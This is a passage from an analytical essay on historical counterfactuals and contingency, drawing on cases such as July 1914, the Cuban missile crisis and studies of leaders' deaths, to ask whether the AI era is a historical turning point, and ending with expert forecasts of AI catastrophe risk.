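Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, sets out rules for using counterfactuals. The best known is the minimal-rewrite rule, which tells historians to change as little of the real past as possible. Historians can reasonably imagine that the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914 failed, because one attacker's bomb had already failed that day and Levy thinks the plot was more likely to fail than to succeed. A democratic Soviet Union in 1945 is a bad counterfactual because it would have required so many earlier changes that nobody could tell which of them prevented the Cold War.

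Historians need to describe even a small hypothetical change precisely. If the assassin had missed Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914 and killed only his wife, Austria-Hungary might have reacted differently than if there had been no attack. It also matters whether the change would have prevented a local war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia or a world war, and whether it would have done so only for that summer or for years.

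The rule treats a choice as a small change if a leader nearly made it, or missed it because a message went astray. A choice that leaders rejected as requiring too great a sacrifice is a large change, because the historian would also have to alter what they wanted or what they could sacrifice. An AI company's decision to stop its research alone, while expecting its rivals to overtake it, would therefore be a large change, even though it is only one decision.

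*On the Function and Nature of Historical Counterfactuals* (2024) argues that tracing what would have happened next in a counterfactual may be harder than choosing where it starts. There are no records of events that did not happen, so historians have to rely on general theories about how people and states behave, and few of these are well established. The assumptions also have to be consistent with each other. The economist Robert Fogel calculated how America would have developed without railways and supposed that cars would have arrived in their place. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a society with the technology to build cars could have built railways too.

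Levy most trusts short chains of events because each extra step might fail to follow from the last. Schwitzgebel doubts effects on the distant future for the same reason. Historians therefore cannot check claims about AI and the next million years by tracing events one at a time. Such claims depend on a lasting mechanism, such as an AGI-enforced institution.

Later events can also return history to its old course. Some historians believe a Vietcong attack on an American base at Pleiku in 1965 led the United States to escalate the Vietnam War. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, said that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another would soon come along. The same may be true of the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914. Suppose he had survived, and each of the next five years had carried a one-in-five chance of another crisis that led to a general war. The chance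 of such a war by 1919 would still have been 67%.

These rules have not produced agreement. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow concludes that the First World War would almost certainly not have happened without the assassination. The historian Paul Schroeder asked instead what it would have taken to keep the peace, and concluded that the necessary changes were too many and too difficult. Levy admits that scholars who emphasise chance and scholars who emphasise social forces often reach opposite conclusions about the same events, as Carr warned. But the rules at least make it possible to see where these scholars disagree.

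### Contingency and slow structures

Lebow and Schroeder could disagree about 1914 even if both thought that every event has a cause, because at least two accounts of historical contingency don't require chance. In *Historical contingency* (1997), Ben-Menahem equates contingency with sensitivity to initial conditions, and necessity with insensitivity to them. *Historical Necessity and Contingency* (2009) treats contingency and necessity as degrees of stability.

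Bouterse (2016), in *Nature and history*, explains the idea by imagining several histories that start out almost the same and follow fixed laws, without randomness. The histories may drift far apart, like balls released on either side of a ridge, or come back together, like balls released at different points on the side of a bowl. Asking whether the First World War was inevitable means asking which pattern fits Europe in 1914.

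How contingent an outcome was depends on how one describes it. A war that began in August 1914 was highly contingent if it needed the assassination, while a general European war at some time before 1920 may have been close to necessary. In the history of science, Bouterse's own subject, people who believe in inevitability usually appeal to nature. They argue that if quarks exist, nearly every civilisation with modern physics will eventually discover them.

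AI may be contingent in some respects and not in others. Several companies are using similar methods and chips, so if one of them failed, another would probably build much the same systems a little later. But nothing in nature determines who will control those systems or what goals their developers will give them. Someone could therefore believe AGI is nearly inevitable and still think its consequences depend on small events.

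The French historian Fernand Braudel had a different reason to doubt that events matter much. He divided historical time into brief events, cycles lasting decades, and the *longue durée*, the slow-changing structures of ordinary life such as how people work, trade and raise families. On the view associated with him, these structures limit what any battle or election can achieve.

An essay from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, applies Braudel's scheme to AI by comparing two invented Americans. Thomas, born in 1865, grows up with mule-drawn ploughs and meals cooked over an open fire, and dies in a world with aeroplanes and atomic bombs. Mary, born in 1945, also lives through many events, but she has cars, wage labour, mass media and the same political institutions all her life. AI would be a structural change if it altered everyday life as much as the changes Thomas lived through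 did. The essay identifies early signs of this in work and shopping, but suggests Braudel would not be convinced yet.

Braudel accepted that a shock could occasionally bring rapid change to structures that normally change slowly. The Black Death killed between 30% and 50% of England's population. The country's rulers passed a law in 1351 to hold down wages and stop workers from changing jobs, but labour was too scarce for them to enforce it, and serfdom decayed. The persistence of old structures therefore makes a pivotal decade less likely but does not rule one out. Whether everyday life changes is also an incomplete test, since a crisis could nearly end in nuclear war and leave most people's routines unchanged.

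### Four cases compared

The table asks the same four questions about three past cases and about AI.

| Case | How different were the possible outcomes? | How many people could change them? | How long did the effects last? | What did contemporaries notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Industrial Revolution, about 1760–1830 | Lasting growth, or a return to stagnation | Thousands, few of them decisive alone | Over 200 years so far | Machines and factories, but rarely that growth would continue |
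| July 1914 | A local war or a settlement, or a general European war | A few dozen rulers, ministers and generals | Decades, and some borders to this day | Little danger until late July, then panic |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | A negotiated withdrawal, or nuclear war | Two leaders, their advisers and a few officers | Decades, mainly through a war that did not happen | Extreme danger, though not all of it |
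| AI development | Ordinary economic change, or lock-in or extinction | Leaders of a few companies and governments, if rivals would not simply replace them | Unknown | Loud warnings, with no agreement about the outcome |

The Industrial Revolution shows how easily experts can miss a pivotal period while living through it. Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo all wrote during its early decades, and none of them expected incomes to keep rising for two centuries. Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, the year James Watt's first commercial steam engines began operating. He explained growth mainly by trade and the division of labour, and expected a country to stop growing once it had all the wealth that its soil, climate and position allowed. In 1798 Malthus argued that population would always strain the food supply. Ricardo, writing in 1817, thought the rising cost of growing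 food would reduce profits until investment stopped. The chapter on machinery he added in 1821 was about whether machines would harm workers.

Their mistake was reasonable, because there was little growth to see. In 1962 the economic historians Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British income per person grew by about 0.5% a year between 1760 and 1800 and by 1.6% a year over the next three decades. In the 1980s Nicholas Crafts cut these figures to about 0.2% and 0.5%, which would mean that income per person rose by only about a quarter in seventy years. The R Street Institute's essay describes an imaginary English labourer (1760–1820) who might have heard of steam engines and spinning frames while digging ditches much as he always had.

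People closer to the factories sometimes saw more. The mill owner Robert Owen wrote in 1815 that the spread of manufacturing was giving the country's people a new character. But Owen, like Li Si, had a cause to promote, so his contemporaries had some reason to discount his claim.

The Industrial Revolution was probably not a critical juncture in Capoccia and Kelemen's sense. It lasted for decades, and no small group decided whether it would happen. Engineers other than Watt were also working on steam engines, so Britain would probably have had better engines before long without him. It is also hard to say how much this period settled, since it ended one kind of economy but made new dangers possible, including nuclear war.

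In July 1914 many fewer people were involved. The historian Samuel Williamson writes in *The Origins of WWI* that the war started when Serbia, Austria-Hungary, Russia and Germany all decided that war, or the risk of it, was acceptable. McMeekin puts still more weight on individuals in *July 1914*, arguing that there might have been no war without a small group of statesmen who used the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand to force a showdown. *Of Butterflies and Tipping Points* (2009), an article on the History News Network, attributes nine million deaths and the fall of four empires to the war that followed.

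Investors had money at stake, yet they seem not to have expected the First World War. *Political risk and the international bond market*, by the historian Niall Ferguson, finds that political events appeared to move London bond prices much less between 1881 and 1914 than in the previous four decades. According to a History News Network report of a lecture by Ferguson, the financial press did not consider the possibility of war until 22 July, more than three weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. Austria-Hungary sent Serbia its ultimatum the next day. The London Review of Books' *Saving the City* describes the panic that followed. Between 20 and 30 July, shares in Canadian Pacific Railway fell by 15% and in Rio Tinto by 24%.

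The Cuban missile crisis was the opposite case. Everyone involved knew it was dangerous, and President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war at between one in three and even. But American leaders did not know that the Soviet Union had already brought short-range nuclear weapons to Cuba. By one crew member's account, the captain of a Soviet submarine wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. A historian comparing the world in September 1962 with the world in November would see little change. This is why Capoccia and Kelemen start from the lowest probability that the eventual outcome reached during a juncture. In 1962 that outcome was peace, and its probability may have fallen quite low.

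Alarm at the time is a poor guide to whether a period is a turning point. It was low at the start of the Industrial Revolution and for most of July 1914, just before the First World War, but high during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The philosopher Arthur Danto thought that people could never fully judge the importance of their own time, because that importance depends on what happens later. Today's widespread alarm about AI therefore does not show whether the period is pivotal.

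### What historians say about AI

The economic historian Adam Tooze thinks people turn to history because it comforts them. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he observes that the popular historical comparisons nearly all have tolerable endings. Fascism lost, and the nuclear arms race did not end in nuclear war. People talk about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, more readily than about Hiroshima. He worries that this leads them to underestimate both the danger and how new the situation is. In another essay, *What times are these?*, he asks why anyone should assume that precedent is relevant at all.

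Brianna Rosen, a technology policy researcher at Oxford, similarly objects to comparisons with the Industrial Revolution. She says in Cybernews' *We think we've seen tech revolutions before* that comparing AI with earlier technologies gives people a false sense of security, because AI differs from them in speed and scale.

Tooze's argument explains why people might choose bad analogies, but a comforting analogy can still be accurate. More specifically, he thinks the AI boom is very different from the Manhattan Project because of how it is funded. The Manhattan Project was a government programme that Washington could have cancelled without crashing the stock market, while the AI boom runs on private fortunes and risky debt.

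In a critical juncture, the usual constraints on leaders loosen. If Tooze is right, AI development may be less of a critical juncture than it looks, because financial pressure leaves AI companies and governments less free to stop than Roosevelt was. The outcomes could still be enormous, but the people who seem to be in charge would have less choice about them. A government willing to accept a crash would have more choice.

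Yuval Noah Harari, whom deBoer criticised for expecting rapid change, also stresses that the full effects of a technology appear slowly. At Davos in January 2026, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, he said that political and business leaders were wrong to judge AI over years or decades, because its real impact would unfold over about 200 years. The first effects of the Industrial Revolution seemed manageable too, and the social and geopolitical upheavals came later. Harari does distinguish AI from other machines, however, calling it an agent that can make decisions and invent tools of its own.

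A decade can be pivotal even if its full effects take 200 years to appear. The clause in the Treaty of Rome was only a few words long, but it reshaped European law over decades. If AI follows that pattern, people could settle a great deal in the next ten years without being able to see what they had settled. But Harari's comparison assumes that AI will spread through society at roughly the pace of earlier technologies. If AI speeds up research and government as well as industry, its effects might take much less than 200 years to appear.

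Other historians see more continuity. In *Temp* (2018), written before the current AI boom, Louis Hyman, a historian of American work, argued that companies had been replacing secure jobs with temporary ones for decades before people blamed apps. On his account, people first decide how to organise work, and technology then helps them do it. Jill Lepore, interviewed by Hedges in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, traces the ideas of today's AI leaders to the technocracy movement of the early twentieth century, which wanted engineers to run society. She thinks the public still has time to change course. An essay from the Hoover Institution likewise argues that the meaning of AI will come from the uses people design for it, a view close to the claim that AI is a normal technology.

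These arguments assume that people will go on making the important decisions. People did so with every earlier technology, including the atomic bomb, so the historical record cannot show whether the assumption will hold for AI. If AI systems remain tools, Hyman's account of work is a good guide, and the important choices will be about laws, jobs and ownership. If they become agents in Harari's sense, the comparison with earlier technologies fails on the most important point, which is who makes the decisions. Tooze's comparison also assumes that the differences between AI and earlier technologies matter more than the similarities. He gives reasons for thinking so about finance, but calling the situation radically new makes it harder to learn from the past.

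The columnist Ross Douthat (2026), in *AI is to future as new world was to 16th century Europe*, compares AI to the New World as Europeans saw it just after Columbus's voyages. They could not tell whether he had found a few useful islands, whole continents, or a realm of supernatural power. They depended on reports from explorers who had reason to exaggerate because they needed money for their next voyage. The continents were real and the Fountain of Youth was not, but nobody in 1500 could have been sure of either. Europeans took decades, and in some respects centuries, to understand what the discovery meant, and Douthat expects people to have much less time to understand AI.

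## Tests of how much small causes change history

Single cases such as the Treaty of Rome show that a small cause can have large effects, but not how often this happens. To find out, researchers have collected large numbers of comparable cases, including two million diplomatic telegrams, 298 attempts to assassinate national leaders, and 48 songs that they released into eight separate markets. They found that people at the time recognised only a small part of what historians later thought important. Chance events such as a leader's death changed some countries for years, but the evidence for effects that last centuries is weaker than it first looked.

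### Whether contemporaries can tell what will matter

Danto's doubt about judging one's own time comes from a thought experiment in *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965). He imagined an "ideal chronicler" who knows everything that has happened up to the present and can analyse it without limit. In 1618 the chronicler could have described every detail of the revolt in Prague, but could not have written that the Thirty Years War had begun, because the rest of the war had not happened yet. The chronicler would also have to predict the interests of later historians, which affect how they judge events.

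The argument leaves open how often people could guess well which events would prove historic. The moon landing and the fall of the Berlin Wall seemed historic at the time and still do. Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting history*, measured this with 1,952,029 cables, the telegrams that the US State Department exchanged with its embassies between 1973 and 1979. They used 22 markings to score how important each cable had seemed at the time, such as its secrecy level and a code word for messages that needed the attention of the president or secretary of state. They then checked which cables government historians had chosen, decades later, for the official published record of American foreign policy. The historians chose 1,723, fewer than one in a thousand.

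The researchers also trained a machine-learning model to stand in for Danto's chronicler, using the text of the cables as well as the markings. They fitted it to the historians' choices for 1973 to 1978 and tested it on about 322,000 cables from 1979, of which the historians had chosen 168.

| Cables from 1979 | Markings at the time | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as important | 770 | 200 |
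| Flagged, and historians chose them | 17 | 27 |
| Flagged, but historians left them out | 753 | 173 |
| Not flagged, but historians chose them | 151 | 141 |

Historians did not choose most of the flagged cables, but the flags were still informative. The markings flagged 10% of the cables that historians later chose and only 0.23% of the rest, which gives a Bayes factor of about 43. The model's flags had a Bayes factor of about 300. MacAskill's guess that one ordinary century in a hundred looks decisive gives a factor of 100. That falls between the other two only by coincidence, since nobody has an archive of centuries to test it on. Historians chose so few cables that, even with factors this large, the odds against being chosen were 44 to 1 for a cable flagged by its markings and about 6 to 1 for one flagged by the model.

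Risi and colleagues conclude that Danto was mostly right, but their result depends on treating each cable as an event. Of the 200 cables the model chose, 27 were correct and 83 of the 173 false alarms were about the same subjects as those 27, so 110 were on a subject that the historians had also picked. *Mining Events with Declassified Diplomatic Documents* (2017) looked for sudden surges in cables about one subject. The two largest surges came from changes in filing and record-keeping. The next ten matched events in standard reference works, including the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat's surprise visit to Israel. Diplomats seem to have been fairly good at noticing major events and bad at knowing which documents about them would matter. Saying that AI will be important is more like naming an event than picking a document, so it is probably the easier kind of judgement.

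The missed cables are a bigger problem for anyone trying to judge the present. One of the lowest-scoring cables that historians chose was part of a review of the State Department's policy against hiring gay people. The sender had marked it as administrative and left it unclassified. It became important because attitudes to gay rights later changed, which the sender could not have known and the model could not have taken into account.

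The importance score is itself a reconstruction, since two historians set its weights after reading hundreds of the cables. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (2016) also found that 22% of messages marked "Secret" were missing from the electronic database, compared with 6.5% of less sensitive ones. The study provides little evidence about people who say they live in historic times, because diplomats who marked a cable urgent were not making a claim about history. Matthew Connelly, a historian who worked on the study, generalised anyway, telling Scientific American that there is "a kind of narcissism of the present".

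### New ideas in the French Revolution's parliament

*Individuals, Institutions, and Innovation in the Debates of the French Revolution* (Barron, Huang and colleagues, 2017) studied influence over hours and days, using 44,913 speeches from the National Constituent Assembly, which sat from July 1789 to September 1791. The researchers used a computer model to describe each speech as a mixture of 100 topics. They then calculated how surprising each mixture was given the speeches before it (novelty) and given the speeches after it (transience). Novelty minus transience gives resonance, which is high when a speech differs from earlier ones and later speakers follow it.

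Suppose there are only two topics, and speakers have been spending 90% of their words on taxes and 10% on the Church. A deputy then reverses these proportions. The surprise of a mixture p compared with a mixture q is the sum of p × log₂(p/q) over the topics, so the novelty of this speech is:

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.9) = 2.5 bits

If the next speakers go back to taxes, the transience is also 2.5 and the resonance is zero. If they keep talking about the Church in the new proportions, the transience is zero and the resonance is 2.5.

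On average, the more novel a speech was, the sooner its pattern faded. But novel speeches still had more resonance than if the Assembly had treated old and new patterns alike. This preference for novelty lasted about a hundred speeches, or roughly a day, and disappeared over longer periods. Robespierre and another radical, Pétion, worked with it by introducing new patterns that others copied, while the conservative Abbé Maury worked against it and was unusually good at keeping debates on their existing course.

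The most lasting change in the Assembly was the growing power of its committees, which visitors in the public gallery in 1790 could easily have missed because they would have been watching the orators. From about the end of October 1790, committee proposals introduced a great deal of new language but had little resonance for speeches so novel, because deputies increasingly passed them without debate. By this measure, a committee that could make law without a debate looks less influential than an orator who started one. In 1793, after the Assembly had dissolved, the Committee of Public Safety effectively replaced the republican government and had thousands of people executed.

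### Leaders who died by chance

In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken tested whether replacing a country's leader can change its economic growth. Comparing growth before and after any change of leader would be misleading, because recessions can make presidents lose elections and slow growth makes coups more likely. Jones and Olken therefore studied 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000, since the timing of these deaths had little to do with the economy.

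They compared average growth in the five years before each death with the five years after it. If leaders made no difference, the change in growth would vary no more than it does around ordinary years. If leaders do matter, the variance should be larger:

variance compared with normal = 1 + 5θ²(1 − ρ) ÷ σ²

Here θ is the extra growth per year under a leader one standard deviation better than average, and ρ is the correlation between the quality of one leader and the next. The usual year-to-year variation in growth, σ, was about 6 percentage points in these countries. The actual variance was 31% above normal. If the quality of successive leaders is uncorrelated (ρ = 0), θ is about 1.5 percentage points a year, enough to make an economy about 16% larger after ten years. When Jones and Olken repeated the test with the deaths dated five or six years earlier, they found nothing unusual.

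The effect came from autocracies, where θ was about 2.1 points. It was strongest where autocrats had no political parties or legislature to restrain them. In democracies, a leader's death had no detectable effect on growth. This fits Capoccia and Kelemen's idea that choices matter more when powerful people face fewer limits than usual. The clearest single cases are also autocracies. Growth in China averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterwards, and in Mozambique it rose from −7.7% under Samora Machel to 2.4% afterwards. But Jones and Olken picked these cases because they were dramatic, and growth did not seem to change after many of the other deaths.

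Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to estimate each national leader's contribution to growth separately and found that few had a statistically significant effect. They conclude that it is hard to know which leaders are good for growth. So even when growth depends on who rules, people who want to improve it may have little influence, in MacAskill's sense, because they can't tell which ruler would do better.

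Jones and Olken also studied assassinations in *Hit or Miss?* (2007), which covers 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, 59 of which succeeded. They assumed that once an assassin has fired a gun or set off a bomb, luck largely decides whether the leader dies. In November 1939, for example, Hitler left a Munich beer hall early to catch a train because bad weather had stopped him from flying back to Berlin. If he had stayed 13 minutes longer, a bomb would probably have killed him. Jones and Olken therefore used countries whose leaders survived to estimate what would have happened in the others if their leaders had lived. Before the attacks, the two groups of countries were alike in wealth, democracy and involvement in war, though they differed somewhat in population.

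Countries whose autocrat died were 13 percentage points more likely to become democratic within a year than those whose autocrat survived. The gap was 19 points after ten years but much smaller after twenty. Killing a democratic leader had no detectable effect on political institutions. The deaths also seem to have worsened small conflicts and, on weaker evidence, shortened large wars.

On average, whether an assassin succeeded made no difference to whether a new war began. Jones and Olken remark that, taken literally, this suggests the First World War might have started even if Franz Ferdinand had survived. But their data doesn't include him, because he was an heir and not a ruler. The average could also be zero because a few deaths started wars and a few prevented them. The result therefore doesn't settle historians' disagreement about 1914.

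Jones and Olken compare successful attempts to assassinate leaders with failed ones, rather than with no attempt at all. About three quarters of attempts fail, and there is some evidence that a failed attempt makes democracy slightly less likely. Jones and Olken estimate that these small effects roughly cancel the larger effects of the attempts that succeed. Assassination attempts therefore make history less predictable but, on average, don't move it much in any one direction.

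### The same songs in eight worlds

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran parallel copies of a small music market, which nobody can do with a country's history. They showed 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, a list of 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to, rate and download the songs. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly divided the others among eight "worlds", in which people could also see how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song.

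All the songs started with no downloads, so differences between the worlds could come only from chance and from people following each other. Different songs became hits in different worlds, and popular songs won a larger share of downloads than in the group that chose independently. Both effects were stronger when the researchers ranked the songs by downloads instead of showing them in random order. The songs that people liked most when choosing alone rarely did badly, and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

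A follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, reversed the download counts so that unpopular songs appeared popular. This false popularity became real for most songs, but the very best songs eventually regained their popularity.

The experiments show path dependence directly, which historical records almost never can. They also suggest why success looks inevitable in hindsight. People in any one world would have seen wide agreement about which songs were good, and could not have known that another world agreed on different ones. But every world had a few big hits and many songs that hardly anyone downloaded, so someone could have predicted fairly well how unequal the market would be, even though nobody could have named the winner.

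Salganik and colleagues warn that real music markets differ from their experiment, and they expect social influence to be stronger there because of advertising and the media. Choosing a song is also a much smaller decision than choosing a technology or a constitution. The experiment is most relevant to choices where people benefit from copying others, such as which of several similar AI systems to build a business around. It is less relevant to choices such as aeroplane design, where physical facts determine how well a design works, however many people buy it.

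### Inventions that several people made

Technology often seems to depend little on individuals, and physical facts may explain why. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, usually within a few years of each other. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both thought of natural selection. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany separately developed the jet engine in the 1930s, and Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce later invented the integrated circuit within months of each other. If any one of these people had died young, someone else would probably have made the same discovery or invention soon afterwards.

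A list of simultaneous inventions can make invention look more inevitable than it is, because nobody can list the possible inventions that everyone missed. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price illustrated this with a thousand blindfolded men who each reach for one of a thousand apples on a tree. On average, 37% of the apples get no hands, 37% get one and 26% get two or more. More than one man reaches for about four in ten of the apples that anyone touches, yet over a third of all the apples stay on the tree. With three thousand men, only about 5% would be left. Simultaneous invention is strong evidence of inevitability only when there are many more inventors than inventions within reach.

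Many of Ogburn and Thomas's inventors read the same journals, so they were not searching fully independently. Writing is a better test of inevitability because people in Mesopotamia and Mesoamerica invented it without any contact with each other. This suggests that large settled societies tend to develop writing eventually. But the two inventions were more than two thousand years apart. An invention can be almost inevitable in the long run and still arrive at very different times in different places, and those differences can determine which societies conquer which.

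Leaders and inventors may therefore both matter, but to different outcomes. Even when an invention is nearly inevitable, it is still uncertain who will have it first. Several countries would eventually have built atomic bombs, but it mattered a great deal that only one had them in 1945.

### Effects that last for centuries

The effects of an assassination on democracy had mostly faded after twenty years, but other researchers claim to have found effects that lasted for centuries. Melissa Dell (2010) studied the *mita*, under which Spanish colonial rulers forced some districts in the Andes to send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. She found that people just inside the *mita*'s old boundary are still poorer than people just outside it, two hundred years after the system ended. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth (2012) found that German towns whose people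 had murdered Jews during the Black Death had more antisemitic violence in the 1920s and more votes for the Nazis.

These findings bear on contingency differently. If Dell is right, a colonial decision about where to draw a line has affected incomes for centuries. Voigtländer and Voth use the medieval massacres as a sign of how antisemitic a town already was. Their evidence suggests that an attitude lasted six hundred years, but it doesn't show that the massacres caused what happened later. An attitude that lasts that long is more like one of Braudel's slow structures than a turning point.

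In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Kelly (2019) argued that many such results could come from chance, because places near each other tend to be alike. On a map that showed income as height, rich areas would form broad hills and poor areas broad valleys. A map of some unrelated fact, such as medieval heresy trials, would have hills and valleys too. With only a few of each, there is a good chance that the hills on one map will line up with the hills or valleys on the other. A researcher who treats every town as a separate piece of evidence will then find a strong relationship where none exists.

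Kelly simulated this with 200 places scattered over a square and pairs of unrelated variables. When similarity between places faded out over about a third of the square's width, nearly half of the comparisons looked statistically significant, compared with about 5% expected without such similarity. In one simulation from a later paper with the same title, Conley and Kelly (2024) used 250 towns so similar to their neighbours that they carried about as much information as 12 independent towns.

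Kelly then looked at 27 published studies and found that only about a quarter of the results were robust to this problem. In *Understanding Persistence*, which covers 25 studies, he reports that simple checks for geographical trends typically cut the effects by more than half. Conley and Kelly tested the main result of 30 studies. Adding only a smooth geographical trend to the regression from Dell's study raised its p-value from 0.001 to 0.32, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. The same change left the p-value for the German towns at 0.012, and raised the p-value for a well-known study linking the slave trade to poverty in Africa from 0.003 to 0.022. With their full method, which also allows for the similarity of neighbouring places, only 2 of the 30 results were significant at the 5% level.

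In *Persistence*, Voth questions whether these criticisms are valid. He accepts that there are many problems with misattribution and with researchers searching for significant results, but concludes that persistence is real and that the interesting question is when it breaks down. Voth has a stake in this because he co-authored the German study, though that study passed the simple check. The study also found that antisemitism persisted less in towns with much trade or immigration, which partly answers his question.

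Conley and Kelly say that the data can't settle whether history has lasting effects, and that the legacy of the past could be overwhelming or trivial. Allowing for geography can also remove a real effect. If slave traders took more people from some coasts than others, the damage would follow a geographical trend, and a method that removes such trends would remove part of the damage from the estimate. The fairest conclusion is that some effects probably last for centuries but that researchers have measured very few of them reliably. Even six hundred years is short compared with the billion years in Schwitzgebel's argument that effects wash out.

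### Using these tests on a period without precedent

All of these methods depend on comparing similar cases. Jones and Olken compared leaders who were assassinated with leaders who survived attempts, Salganik and colleagues compared eight separate groups of participants, and Dell compared villages on either side of a boundary. AI development has only one history, which is still unfolding, so no such comparison is available. The results can still help people estimate how much individuals and accidents usually matter, which is a better starting point than a few memorable examples such as the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand.

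However, these studies are a poor guide to rare events, because most of them estimate averages and the hinge of history claim is about an extreme case. Suppose that one in every 500 leaders' deaths changed the world for thousands of years. A sample of 59 deaths would have an 89% chance of containing none of these. Even if it did contain one, twenty years of data on each country could not show that the effects would last that long.

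The finding about autocrats is more likely to apply to AI because it has an explanation, which is that individuals matter more when they face fewer constraints. If AI allowed rulers to do without the officials, soldiers and voters they now depend on, a ruler's character could affect far more than a few percentage points of growth. But Jones and Olken's test might not detect this, because it measures how much changes when one leader replaces another. As successive leaders become more alike, ρ in their formula approaches one and the extra variance disappears, so the test would show no effect for a dictator whose successors were exactly like him.

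## What forecasts show about how open the future is

Since 2022, researchers have asked AI scientists, other experts and people with good forecasting records to predict what AI will do and how dangerous it will be. The answers are uncertain, and two well-informed groups can differ by a factor of eight. Most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve. Some economists look instead at interest rates, which should rise if investors expect AI either to make everyone rich or to kill everyone.

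### How a pivotal period would look in advance

Someone who thinks the coming decades are pivotal should give very different outcomes a real chance, and should expect their own forecasts to change a lot as events unfold. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to a catastrophe by 2100. She expects that by 2040 she will either have lowered this to 2% (an 80% chance) or raised it to 42% (a 20% chance). These average out at 10%, as they must, because a forecaster who knew which way she was going to move should move now. For a consistent forecaster, the expected fall in variance equals the average squared change in the forecast:

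0.8 × 0.08² + 0.2 × 0.32² = 0.0256

Her variance today is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and she expects it to fall by 28% by 2040. If she expected her probability to end up at either 9% or 11%, the expected fall would be about 0.1%.

Some of that fall might come from her learning more rather than from events settling the outcome. To see whether people can affect the outcome, she also needs conditional forecasts, such as the risk if governments slow AI down and the risk if they don't. If the two risks are nearly the same, that choice has little effect on the risk, even if the period is eventful.

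The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, collected forecasts about AI catastrophe in May and June 2026. Its paper *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert gives a 2% chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a 10% chance if by 2030 it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

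Finding out whether the slow or rapid scenario is true would remove little of the forecast's variance, even though the risk is five times higher in the rapid one. If the two scenarios are equally likely, the overall risk is 6% and the variance is 0.0564. Learning which is true would move the forecast four percentage points up or down, reducing the variance by only 0.0016, or about 3%. Even in the rapid scenario, these experts think a catastrophe on this scale is unlikely, so most of their uncertainty would remain after 2030.

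These figures also do not show that slowing AI down would cut the risk from 10% to 2%. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 2026 post by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, uses an election to explain why. Forecasters might expect a weak economy if the Democrats win, but only because voters tend to reject the party in power when the economy is already weak. Similarly, a world with rapid AI progress may also be one where governments regulate badly or rival companies distrust each other, and slowing progress would not remove those causes of risk.

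### Disagreement between forecasters and uncertainty within each

When experts disagree about AI, it is tempting to treat the size of the disagreement as a measure of how open the future is. The two are quite different. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 2% chance and another gives it 20%, and an outsider trusts them equally. The outsider's probability is 11%, so the total variance is 0.11 × 0.89, or 0.098. It has two parts:

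- Uncertainty within each forecaster: the average of 0.02 × 0.98 and 0.20 × 0.80, which is 0.090.
- Disagreement between them: each is 0.09 away from the average, and 0.09² is 0.008.

Disagreement between the two forecasters accounts for only about 8% of the total uncertainty. If the outsider learned which forecaster was right, nearly all the uncertainty would remain, because even the more worried of the two thinks the catastrophe probably won't happen. Disagreement accounts for most of the uncertainty only when people are confident in opposite directions. For example, it makes up 96% of the total when the forecasts are 1% and 99%.

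The balance also depends on the question. Forecasters can disagree much more about a date or a quantity, since two people can each give a narrow range and put those ranges far apart. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) found that, for its own questions, disagreement between forecasters and each forecaster's own uncertainty each accounted for about half of the total variation.

A small share of the variance can still matter a great deal to someone deciding what to do. The forecaster who gives a probability of 20% expects ten times as many deaths as the one who gives 2%, and would be willing to spend far more on prevention.

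### Why uncertain forecasts don't prove that the world is open

A forecaster who gives an outcome a 50% chance may be uncertain about something already fixed, such as the path of an asteroid no one has tracked. Whether today's training methods can produce a superhuman AI that stays obedient may also be fixed already.

Better forecasters would help show how much of our uncertainty about the future comes from ignorance. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a major forecasting contest, in September 2026, the first time an AI had done so. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander puts the odds at about 70 to 30 that AI systems will keep improving rather than level off slightly above the best people. He reasons that levelling off would suggest people were already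 close to the limit of what anyone can predict, while further improvement would mean events had been more predictable than people realised.

If AI forecasters' accuracy levelled off, that would be weaker evidence of an open future than it seems, because the forecasters might lack the relevant facts. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem by testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing, and play on as many times as they like, so they can measure directly how much the outcomes vary and how much one decision changed them.

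### The tournament of 2022

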